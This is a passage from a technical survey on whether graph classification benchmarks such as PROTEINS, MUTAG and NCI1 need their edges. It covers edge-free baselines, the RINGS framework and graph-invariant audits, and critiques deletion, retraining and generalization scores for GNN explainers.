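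Luzhnica, Day and Lio (2019), in *On Graph Classification Networks, Datasets and Baselines*, found that a network with no access to edges reached 80.2% on D&D and 75.7% on PROTEINS, better than most published GNN results on the same splits. With a single layer of message passing, fixed random weights did about as well on PROTEINS (76.3%) as trained ones (75.6%), so learning how to combine neighbours did not help. In a poster, *On graph classification, datasets & baselines*, they compared the network without edges to four graph kernels. It beat all four on D&D and three on PROTEINS.

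DiffPool was the main exception, with published accuracies of 81.2% on D&D and 78.1% on PROTEINS. When Errica and colleagues retested it, they got 75.0% and 73.7%, both below their baseline. The original figures may have been measured on validation graphs. DiffPool's developers had also added each node's degree and clustering coefficient (how many of its neighbours are joined to one another) to the features, while Errica and colleagues had not.

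Simple summaries also do well on graphs without node features. *A simple yet effective baseline for non-attributed graph classification* (2018) describes one based on the degrees of each node and its neighbours, and calls for new benchmarks because this baseline performed so well. The summary uses edges, but only those near each node.

Later work has found the same pattern in PROTEINS. In experiments by Müller and colleagues (2024), an ordinary decision tree given only the numbers of helices, sheets and turns averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 70% for a GIN. Adding the number of nodes of each degree lowered the tree's accuracy to 71%.

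Newer models may do better. One candidate is the decision-tree method for graphs in *TREE-G* (2022), which beat other tree-based methods on all 17 of the paper's tasks and rivalled popular GNNs. But high accuracy alone does not show that a model benefits from a protein's edges, since DiffPool's results moved by four to six points between two evaluations. The model would have to beat a well-tuned baseline with the same splits and features. Tuning matters in node classification too. *Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* reports that, after thorough tuning, a neural network that didn't use edges came close to solving PubMed, a network of scientific papers, but remained well behind the graph methods on two similar datasets, Cora and CiteSeer.

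### The rule that GraphChef learned

GraphChef, the network built from decision trees, also gives a readable rule for PROTEINS. Müller and colleagues report that it classifies a protein as an enzyme if either of these conditions holds:

- At most eight nodes are helices or turns.
- At most three nodes are sheets.

The rule uses no message passing, so the edges don't affect the prediction. On MUTAG, however, the same type of network learned a rule that depends on how atoms are connected. Müller and colleagues had found a similar counting rule for PROTEINS with the 2022 version of the network and noted that it agreed with the results of Errica and colleagues.

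The rule is this simple partly because the trees were pruned. Before pruning, GraphChef's trees for PROTEINS had 206 decision points on average. Müller and colleagues removed those that did not improve accuracy on held-out graphs, which left about nine, and test accuracy stayed at 71%. The larger trees may have used edges in some of their decisions, but the network did not need them.

### When a highlighted region is not a motif

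To illustrate the problem, Müller and colleagues use a protein with two sheets and nine other nodes. GraphChef classifies it as an enzyme because it has no more than three sheets. An explainer might highlight the two sheets, and if they are joined, a reader could easily conclude that connected pairs of sheets are typical of enzymes. But the sheets don't have to be connected, and there don't have to be two of them.

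Deleting the sheets would not change the prediction, because a protein with no sheets also passes the test. Under this rule, removing nodes can never turn an "enzyme" prediction into "non-enzyme". If the model outputs a probability of 1 for its chosen class, every explanation of an "enzyme" prediction gets a perfect sufficiency score of 0 and the worst comprehensiveness score, also 0. Deletion scores therefore cannot distinguish a good explanation from a random one.

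"Non-enzyme" predictions have the opposite problem of too many explanations. The rule requires at least four sheets and nine other nodes. In a protein with 10 sheets and 20 other nodes, any four sheets and any nine of the others are enough for the prediction, which gives

$$\binom{10}{4}\binom{20}{9} = 210 \times 167{,}960 \approx 35 \text{ million}$$

equally good sets of 13 nodes. Some explainers consider only connected subgraphs, so they would pick one of the sets whose nodes happen to be joined. The result would look like a motif, even though the connections came from the explainer's search and not from the model.

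An explainer that ignores edges can still produce something that looks like a motif. In a PROTEINS graph of average size, about one in ten pairs of nodes shares an edge. Thirteen nodes chosen at random would have about eight edges among them, enough to form small connected groups.

A subgraph is a poor way to express a count. *Logical Distillation of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) gives the example of a rule that a graph must have more than 12 nodes, which is simple to state but hard to express as a subgraph. GraphChef's rule for PROTEINS is of this kind, and it never predicts "non-enzyme" for a graph with 12 nodes or fewer. The evidence for an "enzyme" prediction can also be something missing from the graph. Adding two sheets anywhere in Müller and colleagues' example would change the prediction to "non-enzyme", but an explainer that scores only the existing nodes cannot show this.

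## Testing thirteen datasets by altering their edges or features

The baselines for the protein datasets removed the edges and kept the node features. Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025), in *No Metric to Rule Them All*, also removed the features and kept the edges, and tried random replacements for both. They retrained GNNs on each altered version of a dataset and checked whether the original still gave the best results. Of the 13 graph classification datasets they tested, only COLLAB, MolHIV and NCI1 appeared to require both the edges and the features.

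### Six versions of each dataset

The framework is called RINGS, short for Relevant Information in Node features and Graph Structure. It compares the original dataset with five altered versions.

| Version | Edges | Node features |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | Original |
| No edges | None | Original |
| All edges | Between every pair of nodes | Original |
| Random edges | Between randomly chosen pairs | Original |
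| Unique features | Original | A different vector for each node in a graph |
| Random features | Original | Random numbers |

A GNN trained without edges is a structure-agnostic baseline because no node has neighbours. When every node is joined to every other, the edges do not distinguish the nodes. To randomise the edges, the method joins each pair of nodes with a fixed probability. If that probability matches the share of pairs joined in the original graph, the average degree stays roughly the same.

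Unique features replace each node's original features, such as atom type, with a vector marking the node's position in a list. The first node gets (1,0,0,…), the second gets (0,1,0,…), and so on. If a dataset lists its nodes in a systematic order, this replacement also adds information about that order to the model's input.

All six versions keep the number of nodes. Where graph size predicts the class, a model can therefore use it in every version.

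### Performance separability

Coupette and colleagues used three common architectures, GAT, GCN and GIN, and followed the same procedure for every version:

1. Tune each architecture separately, trying 64 combinations of settings with five-fold cross-validation.
2. Retrain the tuned models with different data splits and random seeds, and record their test scores.
3. Keep the architecture with the best average score, which gives 100 runs for each version.
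4. Test whether the 100 scores for one version differ from the 100 scores for another.

The scores are accuracy and AUROC, which here measures how well the model ranks graphs by class, not how well an explanation matches a motif.

Performance separability is the distance between two sets of scores. For versions $\varphi$ and $\varphi'$,

$$\xi(\varphi, \varphi') = \max_x \left| F_\varphi(x) - F_{\varphi'}(x) \right|$$

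where $F_\varphi(x)$ is the share of runs that score $x$ or less. This is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, though the framework allows other ways of comparing distributions. Suppose 10 of the 100 original runs have an AUROC of 0.80 or less, compared with 70 of the runs without edges. The gap at 0.80 is 0.6, so the separability is at least 0.6.

A permutation test then checks whether chance could produce such a gap. It pools the 200 scores and, 10,000 times, splits them at random into two groups of 100 and recomputes the gap. If random splits rarely give a gap as large as the real one, the versions are separable. Coupette and colleagues set the significance level at 0.01 and lowered it to correct for the number of comparisons within each dataset.

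With 100 runs per version, even small differences can be separable. On AIDS, a set of 2,000 molecules tested for activity against HIV, the version with unique features reached an AUROC of 0.995 against the original's 0.987, a separable difference. The statistic also responds to differences in spread, so two versions can be separable when their averages are almost equal. All the runs draw on the same graphs, so the test measures variation in training and splitting better than it predicts results on newly collected graphs.

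### Results for the thirteen datasets

MolHIV has 41,127 molecules and a task similar to that of the AIDS dataset. Each graph in Peptides is a short chain of amino acids, with atoms as nodes, and the model predicts which of ten functions the chain has. A COLLAB graph shows a physicist's co-authors, and its class is the physicist's subfield. IMDB-MULTI and REDDIT-MULTI are versions of IMDB-BINARY and REDDIT-BINARY with more classes.

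The table gives the AUROC of the best architecture for each version. Two versions of REDDIT-MULTI ran out of memory.

| Dataset | Original | No edges | All edges | Random edges | Unique features | Random features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.991 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.874 |
| MolHIV | 0.777 | 0.590 | 0.696 | 0.654 | 0.691 | 0.409 |
| MUTAG | 0.874 | 0.867 | 0.874 | 0.865 | 0.908 | 0.838 |
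| NCI1 | 0.843 | 0.679 | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.731 | 0.683 |
| D&D | 0.762 | 0.770 | 0.801 | 0.830 | 0.773 | 0.762 |
| ENZYMES | 0.828 | 0.840 | 0.811 | 0.758 | 0.730 | 0.534 |
| Peptides | 0.591 | 0.565 | 0.596 | 0.580 | 0.549 | 0.447 |
| PROTEINS | 0.782 | 0.786 | 0.782 | 0.780 | 0.758 | 0.765 |
| COLLAB | 0.949 | 0.905 | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.855 | 0.877 |
| IMDB-BINARY | 0.837 | 0.803 | 0.822 | 0.798 | 0.742 | 0.759 |
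| IMDB-MULTI | 0.704 | 0.684 | 0.673 | 0.683 | 0.623 | 0.594 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | 0.846 | 0.749 | 0.817 | 0.875 | 0.862 | 0.797 |
| REDDIT-MULTI | 0.770 | 0.759 | – | 0.805 | – | 0.797 |

On COLLAB, MolHIV and NCI1, the original dataset scores separably higher than all five altered versions on both accuracy and AUROC. Peptides comes close, but adding all edges gives a slightly higher AUROC than the original. On AIDS, D&D, PROTEINS and the two REDDIT datasets, neither the edges nor the features pass the test.

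COLLAB's nodes have no data of their own, so Coupette and colleagues used each node's degree as its feature, as they did for the IMDB and REDDIT datasets. The version without edges therefore still contains structural information, and the apparent need for both structure and features is a need for two kinds of structure.

On PROTEINS, all six versions tie on AUROC. On ENZYMES, removing the edges raises accuracy from 57.2% to 61.5%, while random features bring AUROC close to chance. Removing the edges also raises AUROC, but this gain is less certain. When Coupette and colleagues repeated the comparison with a rank-sum statistic, which is mainly sensitive to differences in typical scores, the original and edgeless versions tied on AUROC but still differed on accuracy.

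MUTAG's atom types are dispensable. Unique features give an AUROC of 0.908, which is not statistically distinguishable from the original's 0.874. This fits the rule that GraphChef learned for MUTAG, which ignores atom types at the start. The evidence on edges is mixed. Removing them lowers both accuracy and AUROC by a statistically distinguishable amount, but random edges do as well as the real ones on accuracy. The average AUROC also falls by only 0.007, and all six versions tie on the rank-sum statistic.

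### Three reasons for a tie

As with the protein baselines, GNNs may perform equally well on the original dataset and the version without edges because the edges are irrelevant to the class or because the GNNs failed to use them. The features may also already contain the information the edges would add.

Williams and Beer's division of information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts shows why a tie cannot distinguish redundant edges from irrelevant ones. Without the edges, an ideal model loses the information unique to them and any synergy between edges and features. It keeps the redundant information, because the features still supply it. A tie therefore suggests that the unique and synergistic parts are zero, but the redundant part could be any size.

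Coupette and colleagues acknowledge this when they define the test, taking a tie as evidence against "(non-redundant)" information. Their results drop that qualifier and label the edges or features "uninformative". Both get this label in PROTEINS, but models reach an AUROC of 0.78 on the dataset, so something in it must be informative. Edges and features may each be enough to predict the class, or the models may be using the number of nodes, which no alteration removes. The second explanation is plausible because GraphChef's rule for PROTEINS classifies any protein with few parts as an enzyme.

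The same label is misleading for MUTAG's features, because atom types are informative even though a model doesn't need them. The decision trees that Müller and colleagues trained on atom counts alone averaged 83% accuracy, and the GNNs with unique features in place of atom types averaged 84%.

Some of the models also seem weak. The best GNN on the original PROTEINS graphs was 60% accurate, about the same as calling every protein an enzyme, whereas the GIN tested by Errica and colleagues was 73% accurate. The tuning selected models by AUROC, which does not require a sensible cut-off between the classes. On the original REDDIT-BINARY graphs, the best accuracy was 78%, compared with 90% for Errica and colleagues' GIN. Their GIN also beat a baseline that received degrees but no edges, so the edges probably do help a well-trained model.

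Weak models can also make edges seem more useful than they are. Without edges, the best GNN on NCI1 reached 56% accuracy, while the atom-counting baseline of Errica and colleagues reached 70%. The edges add about 7 points over that baseline, compared with 21 over the GNN without edges. NCI1 still appears to need its edges, but less than the RINGS figures suggest.

D&D is harder to compare between the two studies. Coupette and colleagues describe it as having no node features of its own, while Errica and colleagues used each node's type as a feature. This may be why GNNs without edges reached 68% accuracy in Coupette and colleagues' study, while the baseline reached 78% in Errica and colleagues' study.

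### Mode complementarity

Tuning and retraining GNNs takes a lot of computing, and the results depend on the models. RINGS therefore includes a second measure, mode complementarity, which needs no training. (A "mode" is either the graph structure or the node features.) For each pair of nodes, it compares how far apart they are in the graph with how different their features are:

$$\gamma = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \left| D_S(i,j) - D_F(i,j) \right|$$

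Here $n$ is the number of nodes, $D_S$ is the distance according to the edges and $D_F$ is the distance between feature vectors. Dividing each kind of distance by its largest value in the graph scales both to between 0 and 1. If the two sets of distances agree, $\gamma$ is 0 and Coupette and colleagues call the information redundant.

For $D_S$, they chose diffusion distance, which is meant to approximate how GNNs pass information along edges. With one diffusion step, it is the ordinary distance between two nodes' rows in the normalised Laplacian. This matrix has 1 on the diagonal, $-1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$ where nodes $i$ and $j$ are joined ($d_i$ is the degree of node $i$), and 0 elsewhere.

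A nitro group on its own makes a three-node example. The nitrogen has degree 2 and each oxygen degree 1, so the rows for oxygen, nitrogen and oxygen are

$$(1,\,-0.71,\,0), \qquad (-0.71,\,1,\,-0.71), \qquad (0,\,-0.71,\,1)$$

The nitrogen's row is 2.52 away from each oxygen's, and the oxygens' rows are 1.41 apart. Dividing both distances by 2.52 gives 1 and 0.56. If the features are atom types, the two oxygens have identical features and the nitrogen differs equally from both. The last column shows the result when $D_S$ is instead the number of steps along the edges.

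| Pair | Features | Diffusion distance | Steps along edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen and first oxygen | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Nitrogen and second oxygen | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The two oxygens | 0 | 0.56 | 1 |

With diffusion distance, $\gamma$ = (0 + 0 + 0.56)/3 = 0.19. Counting the steps between atoms instead gives (0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/3 = 0.67. The same three atoms therefore look largely redundant under the first distance and largely complementary under the second. The number of diffusion steps also affects the result. D&D's average complementarity is 0.33 after one step and 0.80 after ten.

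The formula for $\gamma$ does not use the class labels. Shuffling the labels of all 188 molecules in MUTAG would leave every value of $\gamma$ unchanged, even though the atoms and bonds would no longer be systematically related to the class. Complementarity therefore cannot measure overlap in class information. With one diffusion step, PROTEINS and MolHIV have similar averages, 0.45 and 0.42, yet the versions of PROTEINS tie, while performance on MolHIV depends on both its edges and its features.

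Coupette and colleagues deliberately left out the class so that they could judge the graphs separately from the task. They also report that versions with higher complementarity generally give higher AUROC. The correlation is 0.71 for Peptides but 0.09 for PROTEINS and −0.27 for D&D. Each correlation uses up to 60 points, one for each combination of version and number of diffusion steps, but the points contain only six different AUROC values.

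### Which datasets to keep

The final recommendations also rely on mode diversity, which asks whether the distances within one mode vary enough to be interesting. If $m$ is the average scaled distance between nodes, diversity is

$$\Delta = 1 - |1 - 2m|$$

Diversity is 0 when all nodes are identical or all are equally far apart, and 1 when the average distance is 0.5. The nitro group has a diversity of 0.67 for atom types and 0.29 for diffusion distances.

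| Recommendation | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Keep | MolHIV, NCI1, Peptides |
| Realign | AIDS, D&D, MUTAG, REDDIT-BINARY, REDDIT-MULTI |
| Deprecate | ENZYMES, PROTEINS, COLLAB, IMDB-BINARY, IMDB-MULTI |

Realigning a dataset means giving its graphs a better representation or a different task. Coupette and colleagues think this could work for MUTAG because its graphs are structurally varied. They also note that Debnath and colleagues linked mutagenicity to particular sets of atoms and to three or more fused rings. COLLAB is on the list to deprecate because its diversity is low (0.30 for structure and 0.27 for features), even though it passed the performance test.

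The diversity scores also complicate the account of D&D. If its nodes had no features, or each had a unique one, feature diversity would be 0, but the reported average is 0.13. With 20 equally common amino acid types, 95% of node pairs would differ, giving a diversity of 0.10, and uneven frequencies would raise it slightly. The GNNs may therefore have received the amino acid types. If so, their lower accuracy would have another cause, such as tuning.

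These lists concern how well a dataset tests GNNs, and a dataset worth keeping for that purpose may be unsuitable for testing explainers. On BA-2Motifs, for example, a model could only guess without edges, so the structure would count as informative under RINGS. But RINGS would not detect that a model can use average degree instead of the motif.

### Classifiers built on graph invariants

A more recent audit, *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (von Moos, Alain and Rieck, 2026), can detect that kind of shortcut. It trained classifiers on numbers that describe only a graph's structure, such as how many nodes, edges and triangles it has, or how many steps separate its two most distant nodes. These numbers are called invariants because they do not depend on the order in which the nodes are listed. The node and edge counts alone would expose the shortcut in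 BA-2Motifs.

The study covers 26 datasets and uses XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees. For each dataset, it compares several inputs, including the sum of the node features, the invariants, and both together. The results below are percentages. BACE and BBBP are sets of small molecules.

| Dataset | Measure | Summed features | Invariants | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | Accuracy | 76.6 | 74.2 | 77.1 |
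| NCI1 | Accuracy | 69.7 | 75.3 | 78.7 |
| COLLAB | Accuracy | 58.7 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| REDDIT-BINARY | Accuracy | 77.8 | 90.3 | 90.5 |
| BACE | AUROC | 82.6 | 83.6 | 82.6 |
| BBBP | AUROC | 71.8 | 65.6 | 73.3 |

Testing each input alone helps to distinguish redundancy from irrelevance. On PROTEINS, the invariants alone score well above the 60% or so achieved by always guessing "enzyme", but adding them to the features gains only half a point. The structure is therefore informative, but the features already contain most of that information. The same seems true of BACE, though less clearly, because its summed features include bond data.

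On NCI1, the atom counts and the invariants each add information about the class that the other lacks. The overlap formula gives only a rough estimate of how much they share, since no classifier extracts all the information in its input. If the two classes are equally common and errors fall equally on both, a classifier with accuracy $a$ provides $1 - H(a)$ bits about the class, where $H(a) = -a\log_2 a - (1-a)\log_2(1-a)$. This gives 0.12 bits for the atom counts, 0.19 for the invariants and 0.25 for both, so the overlap is about 0.06 bits. About half of the information the atom counts provide about the class is therefore also in the invariants.

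Some of this overlap may be due to graph size, because the counts of each atom type add up to the total number of atoms, which is also one of the invariants. On REDDIT-BINARY, the number of nodes alone gives 77.8% accuracy, almost the same as the best GNN in the RINGS experiments on the original graphs. The nodes in this dataset have no features, so von Moos and colleagues gave each one the value 1, which makes the sum of the features equal to the number of nodes.

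von Moos and colleagues suggest that if invariants add nothing to the features, structure probably plays only a marginal role. BACE is a counterexample to a literal reading of this advice. The invariants add nothing to its features, yet on their own they do at least as well. A model trained on BACE could rely heavily on structure.

In another experiment, they tested whether invariants could identify which dataset a molecule came from, comparing only molecules with the same number of nodes, the same number of edges and the same average squared degree. The classifier still distinguished BACE molecules from those in other datasets 86% to 89% of the time. Researchers could match a benchmark's positive and negative graphs in the same way to test whether the class remains predictable when size and average degree don't differ.

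### When features repeat the edges

*Revisiting the Necessity of Graph Learning and Common Graph Benchmarks* examines more closely how features can replace edges. The task in each of its seven datasets is to classify the nodes of a single large network, so its results do not carry over directly to graph classification. On Amazon Computers, a network of products that customers buy together, careful tuning raised the accuracy of a feature-only network from a published 44.9% to 82.6%, matching the published result for a GCN. The comparison may favour the feature-only network, because the paper took most GNN results from earlier work without retuning them.

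The paper then varied the number of features. With 100 of the 767 features, the GCN was more than 85% accurate and the feature-only network was over 30 points behind. With all 767, the GCN was barely more accurate, but the gap had shrunk to less than 6 points. On Cora, a network of scientific papers, the gap stayed between 15 and 20 points with more than 600 features.

The paper concludes that the features of Amazon Computers "leak" information about the graph. The extra features may instead describe the products' categories directly and have nothing to do with the edges. Either way, the extra features are redundant for predicting the class, because the GCN could already get the class information they supply from the edges.

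A synthetic experiment shows that node features can leak information about edges. The task was to predict which nodes of a 1,000-node network were joined. When each node had independent random features, the feature-only network did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 49%, while a GCN reached 55%. When each node instead inherited enough of its features from a neighbour, the feature-only network reached about 60%.

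### GNNs that use edges they do not need

*Graph Neural Networks Use Graphs When They Shouldn't* (2023) found that GNNs tend to overfit the edges even when the features are enough to predict the class, and that this makes their predictions worse. The paper also proves that, even with unlimited training data, gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a solution that ignores the edges when it should.

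Overfitting was less of a problem in regular graphs, where every node has the same number of edges. This may help explain why some GNNs do better with artificial edges than with real ones. *Position* (2025), a paper on poor benchmarks in graph learning, replaced the bonds in three molecular datasets with a fixed regular pattern unrelated to the molecule. In five of nine experiments, the artificial edges matched or beat the real ones. On BBBP, one type of GNN did best with no edges. The version of each RINGS dataset that connects every pair of nodes is regular too, and on D&D it gives separably higher accuracy than the original.

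A GNN can depend on edges even when the classes in its dataset can be predicted without them. ENZYMES is a likely example. GNNs trained on its original graphs were about four points less accurate than those trained without edges, but they should have been about as accurate if they had ignored the edges. A faithful explainer might then highlight connections between helices and sheets that a more accurate model would not use. RINGS cannot show whether the explainer should highlight them, because RINGS trains new models on altered graphs, whereas an explanation concerns one model already trained on the originals.

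## Scores that need no ground truth: deletion, retraining and agreement between runs

If the annotated motif may be the wrong answer, researchers can check the explanation against the model instead. Structural redundancy causes problems for all the scores that do this. Most of them delete part of a graph and record how the prediction changes. Some also retrain the model after the deletion, and others compare explanations from repeated runs.

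### Necessity and sufficiency

Tan and colleagues, in *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*, score an explanation with two yes-or-no tests. It is necessary if the predicted class changes when they remove it from the graph. It is sufficient if the predicted class stays the same when they keep only the explanation. PN is the percentage of explanations that are necessary and PS the percentage that are sufficient. Their harmonic mean gives one overall score:

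$$F_{NS} = \frac{2 \cdot PN \cdot PS}{PN + PS}$$

The table shows results for Mutag0, the filtered dataset in which a molecule is mutagenic exactly when it has a benzene-NO₂ group. CF-GNNExplainer looks for a small deletion that changes the prediction, Gem trains a network to generate explanations, and CF² is Tan and colleagues' own method. F1 measures agreement with the annotated group.

| Explainer | PN | PS | $F_{NS}$ | F1 | Average edges |
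|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 71.8 | 97.4 | 82.7 | 68.9 | 15.0 |
| CF-GNNExplainer | 96.3 | 7.5 | 13.9 | 47.4 | 7.7 |
| Gem | 83.0 | 76.4 | 79.6 | 54.7 | 15.0 |
| CF² | 97.4 | 100.0 | 98.7 | 72.6 | 15.0 |

$F_{NS}$ and F1 rank the four explainers in the same order. Their rankings also match on BA-Shapes and on Tree-Cycles, a node classification dataset with cycles attached to a tree, so Kendall's rank correlation is 1.00 on all three datasets. When Tan and colleagues replaced F1 with accuracy, the correlation fell to 0.66 on BA-Shapes and Mutag0. They conclude that $F_{NS}$ can be trusted to compare explainers where no annotation exists.

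Four explainers are too few to support this conclusion. Two random orderings of four items have a 1 in 24 chance of matching, and the three datasets are not independent tests because they compare the same four methods. CF² also optimises necessity and sufficiency directly, so its first place on $F_{NS}$ is unsurprising.

Even in a larger study, agreement with an annotation would support a score only if the annotation describes what the model uses. That is doubtful for BA-Shapes, where Himmelhuber and colleagues found that part of the house was often enough for the correct prediction. If the annotation does not describe what the model uses, a high correlation with it counts against the score.

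An annotation and a deletion score can also easily agree on a motif, and both be wrong about the model, when the motif happens to contain whatever the model uses. In the ten-atom example, the nitro group passed both tests even though the model only counted oxygens.

### Two faults of deletion

Duplicated evidence can hide the importance of each copy, as the spare oxygen did in the ten-atom molecule. If a graph has $k$ copies of some evidence and the model needs only one, deleting fewer than $k$ has no effect. An explanation that marks one of two nitro groups therefore fails the necessity test, just like an explanation that marks neither.

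Deletion can also produce a graph unlike any in the training data. A few bonds cut out of a molecule may not form a molecule, and the model was not trained on such fragments. If its prediction changes, the missing edges may have been important, or the model may be responding to an unfamiliar input.

In *GInX-Eval*, Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) looked for signs of this second fault. They tested sufficiency by giving models only the explanation and measuring how little the predicted probability changed. On BA-2Motifs, randomly chosen edges scored higher than the annotated motif and every explainer tested. On MNISTbin, which turns images of the digits 0 and 1 into graphs, the best score came from reversing the annotation, so that edges outside the digit ranked first.

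They also examined a dataset they call MUTAG. It has 2,951 molecules averaging 30 atoms, so it is probably a subset of Mutagenicity. The GNN's vectors for fragments of toxic molecules were closer to its vectors for non-toxic molecules than to its vectors for the toxic molecules the fragments came from.

These results could mean either that the models predict poorly on fragments or that they never relied on the annotated edges. Amara and colleagues acknowledge that the sufficiency score cannot distinguish between the two.

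### Retraining on the cut graphs

Their remedy, GInX-Eval, lets the model get used to the cut graphs before testing it. The idea comes from work on image classifiers.

1. Train a GNN, run an explainer on every graph and rank each graph's edges.
2. Remove the top 10% of edges from all training and test graphs.
3. Continue training the GNN on the cut training graphs, then measure its accuracy on the cut test graphs.
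4. Repeat with 20%, 30% and so on, up to 90%.

The GInX score is 1 minus the test accuracy, so a high score means the removed edges were informative. Amara and colleagues compared a dozen explainers with three reference rankings. "Truth" puts the annotated edges first, "Inverse" puts them last, and "Random" orders all edges randomly.

The first test of the procedure used BA-HouseGrid, a synthetic dataset in which each graph contains either houses or grids. With retraining, accuracy fell sharply once Truth had removed 10% of the edges. With Random it began to fall after 20%, and with Inverse it did not fall. Without retraining, accuracy fell with all three, even though Inverse removes the edges outside the motifs first.

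Truth and Random caused similar losses of accuracy on every annotated dataset except Benzene, where the task is to detect benzene rings. On these datasets, several explainers, including Integrated Gradients and PGExplainer, removed edges that were less informative than those Random removed. GNNExplainer was among the better methods, but it only matched Random and Truth.

Amara and colleagues give two reasons why Random does so well. It removes some annotated edges by chance, and informative edges are correlated with others, so losing a few can do as much damage as losing many. The size of the annotation may also matter. In their MUTAG dataset, about 4% of edges are annotated. Once Truth has removed 10% of the edges, the annotated ones are typically gone, and more than half of the removed edges are unannotated. The annotation doesn't rank those edges, so Truth's order is mostly random from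 then on.

On the same dataset, a GIN was 91% accurate on intact molecules and still 85% accurate after random changes to half of the edges. Amara and colleagues suggest that many edges are redundant or correlated. Using Truth to remove 90% of the edges lowered the retrained model's accuracy by 0.18 according to one passage of the paper and by 28% according to another.

### What retraining measures

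Retraining solves the problem of unfamiliar graphs by changing the model. The score then measures the class information left in the data, which may have little to do with what the original model used.

Retraining without the motif hides the loss of any redundant information, as it did when Coupette and colleagues retrained GNNs without edges. If the rest of the graph can completely replace the motif, an ideal retrained model performs just as well, whether the original model relied on the motif or on the rest of the graph.

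In the constructed dataset where every positive molecule has a nitro group and at least two oxygens, a GNN might classify molecules by recognising nitro groups. Cutting the nitro group's bonds while leaving its atoms in place would then ruin the predictions, but with further training the GNN could learn to count oxygens and become perfectly accurate again. The retraining score for the nitro bonds would be 0, although the original model depended on them entirely.

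How much a retrained model recovers also depends on what information it can get from the remaining graph. Amara and colleagues' GNNs used max pooling, so they could not easily rely on a total count of atoms, as a GNN with sum pooling could. Their main version of the test also removes nodes as well as edges, which removes some of the atom count information.

They tried a softer version that keeps every node and edge but gives zero weight to the edges that the main version removes. On their MUTAG dataset, the retrained GNN lost 10 points of accuracy with Truth, compared with 28 in the main version. They attribute the difference to zero-weight edges, which can still carry messages in their models. The intact atom counts could also have helped the GNN.

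The choice of which edges to remove can itself reveal the class. Suppose an explainer ranks carbon–carbon bonds first in molecules that the GNN classifies as mutagenic and other bonds first in the rest. A retrained model could then distinguish the classes by which bonds are missing. Accuracy would stay high, and the removed bonds would seem uninformative.

The Inverse result on BA-HouseGrid is similarly ambiguous. Accuracy stayed high after retraining, so a GNN can learn the classes from the motif edges alone. Removing the edges outside the motifs lowered the original GNN's accuracy. This may have happened because the resulting graphs were unlike those it was trained on, as Amara and colleagues believe, or because it had been using a property of the whole graph and learned to use the motifs only during retraining.

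Retraining is more useful for checking a dataset's annotation, one of the uses Amara and colleagues propose. If accuracy collapses when the model is retrained without the annotated edges, those edges hold class information that the model cannot find elsewhere. Amara and colleagues do not recommend retraining as a routine score because it takes so much computation.

### What counts as removing an edge

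Scores computed without retraining the model have a further ambiguity. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, from November 2026, compares deleting an edge with blocking the messages that pass along it. The two can give different results in a layer that averages the messages from a node's neighbours. The nitrogen in nitromethane, for example, has three neighbours, a carbon and two oxygens. If we delete both bonds to oxygen, only the carbon's message is left, so it counts in full. If we block the two oxygen messages instead, they become zeros, but the layer still divides by three, so the carbon's message counts for a third.

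GINs add messages without normalising them, so the two methods give the same result, as the study confirmed on nine datasets. The results can differ in GCNs, which scale messages by the nodes' degrees, and in GATv2, whose attention weights sum to 1 across a node's neighbours.

An explainer may also remove edges while it is working. The study therefore built two versions of Integrated Gradients for edges, one based on deletion and one on blocking, and scored the rankings from both versions by both methods. The score is the area under a curve that shows how far the model's raw output falls as the top-ranked edges go, from none to half of them. (An undirected edge counts as two here, one for each direction.)

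| MUTAG model | Scored by deletion: lead of the deletion-based ranking | Scored by blocking: lead of the blocking-based ranking | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.738 |
| GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.297 |

Each ranking scores better when the evaluation matches the way it was built. The sum measures how much the comparison depends on the choice of evaluation, and would be zero if that choice made no difference. For the GCN, a lead of 0.438 over half of the edges means the raw output fell by about 0.88 more on average. The same pattern appeared in nine of the 11 combinations of dataset and model that the study could analyse.

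The study also scored single GNNExplainer rankings both ways. The two scores differed detectably in seven of the 11 combinations, none of them on MUTAG. The average gap on MUTAG was 0.034 for the GCN (95% interval −0.140 to 0.183) and −0.007 for GATv2 (−0.058 to 0.049). On Mutagenicity, the gap for the GCN was 0.209 (0.157 to 0.258). MUTAG has only about 19 test molecules per split, so the study could have missed a modest effect there. The Integrated Gradients results do show that a fixed ranking's score can change on MUTAG, because the sum would have been zero if both rankings had kept their scores.

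Researchers can deal with this ambiguity by reporting which method they used, as the study recommends. Duplicated evidence affects both methods, so it remains a problem even when the method is reported.

### Ranking explainers by generalization

Another proposal is to judge an explanation by whether it helps a new model perform well on unfamiliar data. In *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Zhang, Betala and Agarwal (2026) reason that the true cause of a label should keep predicting it when other properties of the graphs change, while a feature that is only correlated with the label may not.

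They sort the graphs by a property such as molecular weight, divide them into four groups, train on one group and test on the others. During training, a penalty discourages the GNN from responding to nodes outside the explanation. The Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) is the percentage by which this guided model outperforms an ordinary one:

$$\text{EGS} = \frac{P_{\text{guided}} - P_{\text{ordinary}}}{P_{\text{ordinary}}} \times 100\%$$

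Here $P$ is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, measured on the unfamiliar graphs. Zhang and colleagues trained 11,200 models across two synthetic and two molecular datasets. In their main table, guidance from the annotated motifs improved all 32 results, by between 0.01% and 10.58%. In the two comparisons they present in detail, the annotated motifs also gave larger gains than any of the eight explainers.

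The gains are probably smaller than they look. For each group of graphs, Zhang and colleagues report the highest score among the remaining three. If guidance had no effect and the three scores varied independently around zero, the highest would still be positive seven times in eight. Picking the maximum therefore inflates the improvement. Some of it is still likely to be real, because thirty-two positive results would be unlikely even with this selection. With a GIN, however, guidance from the annotated motifs made generalization worse in two of the four groups of one molecular dataset.

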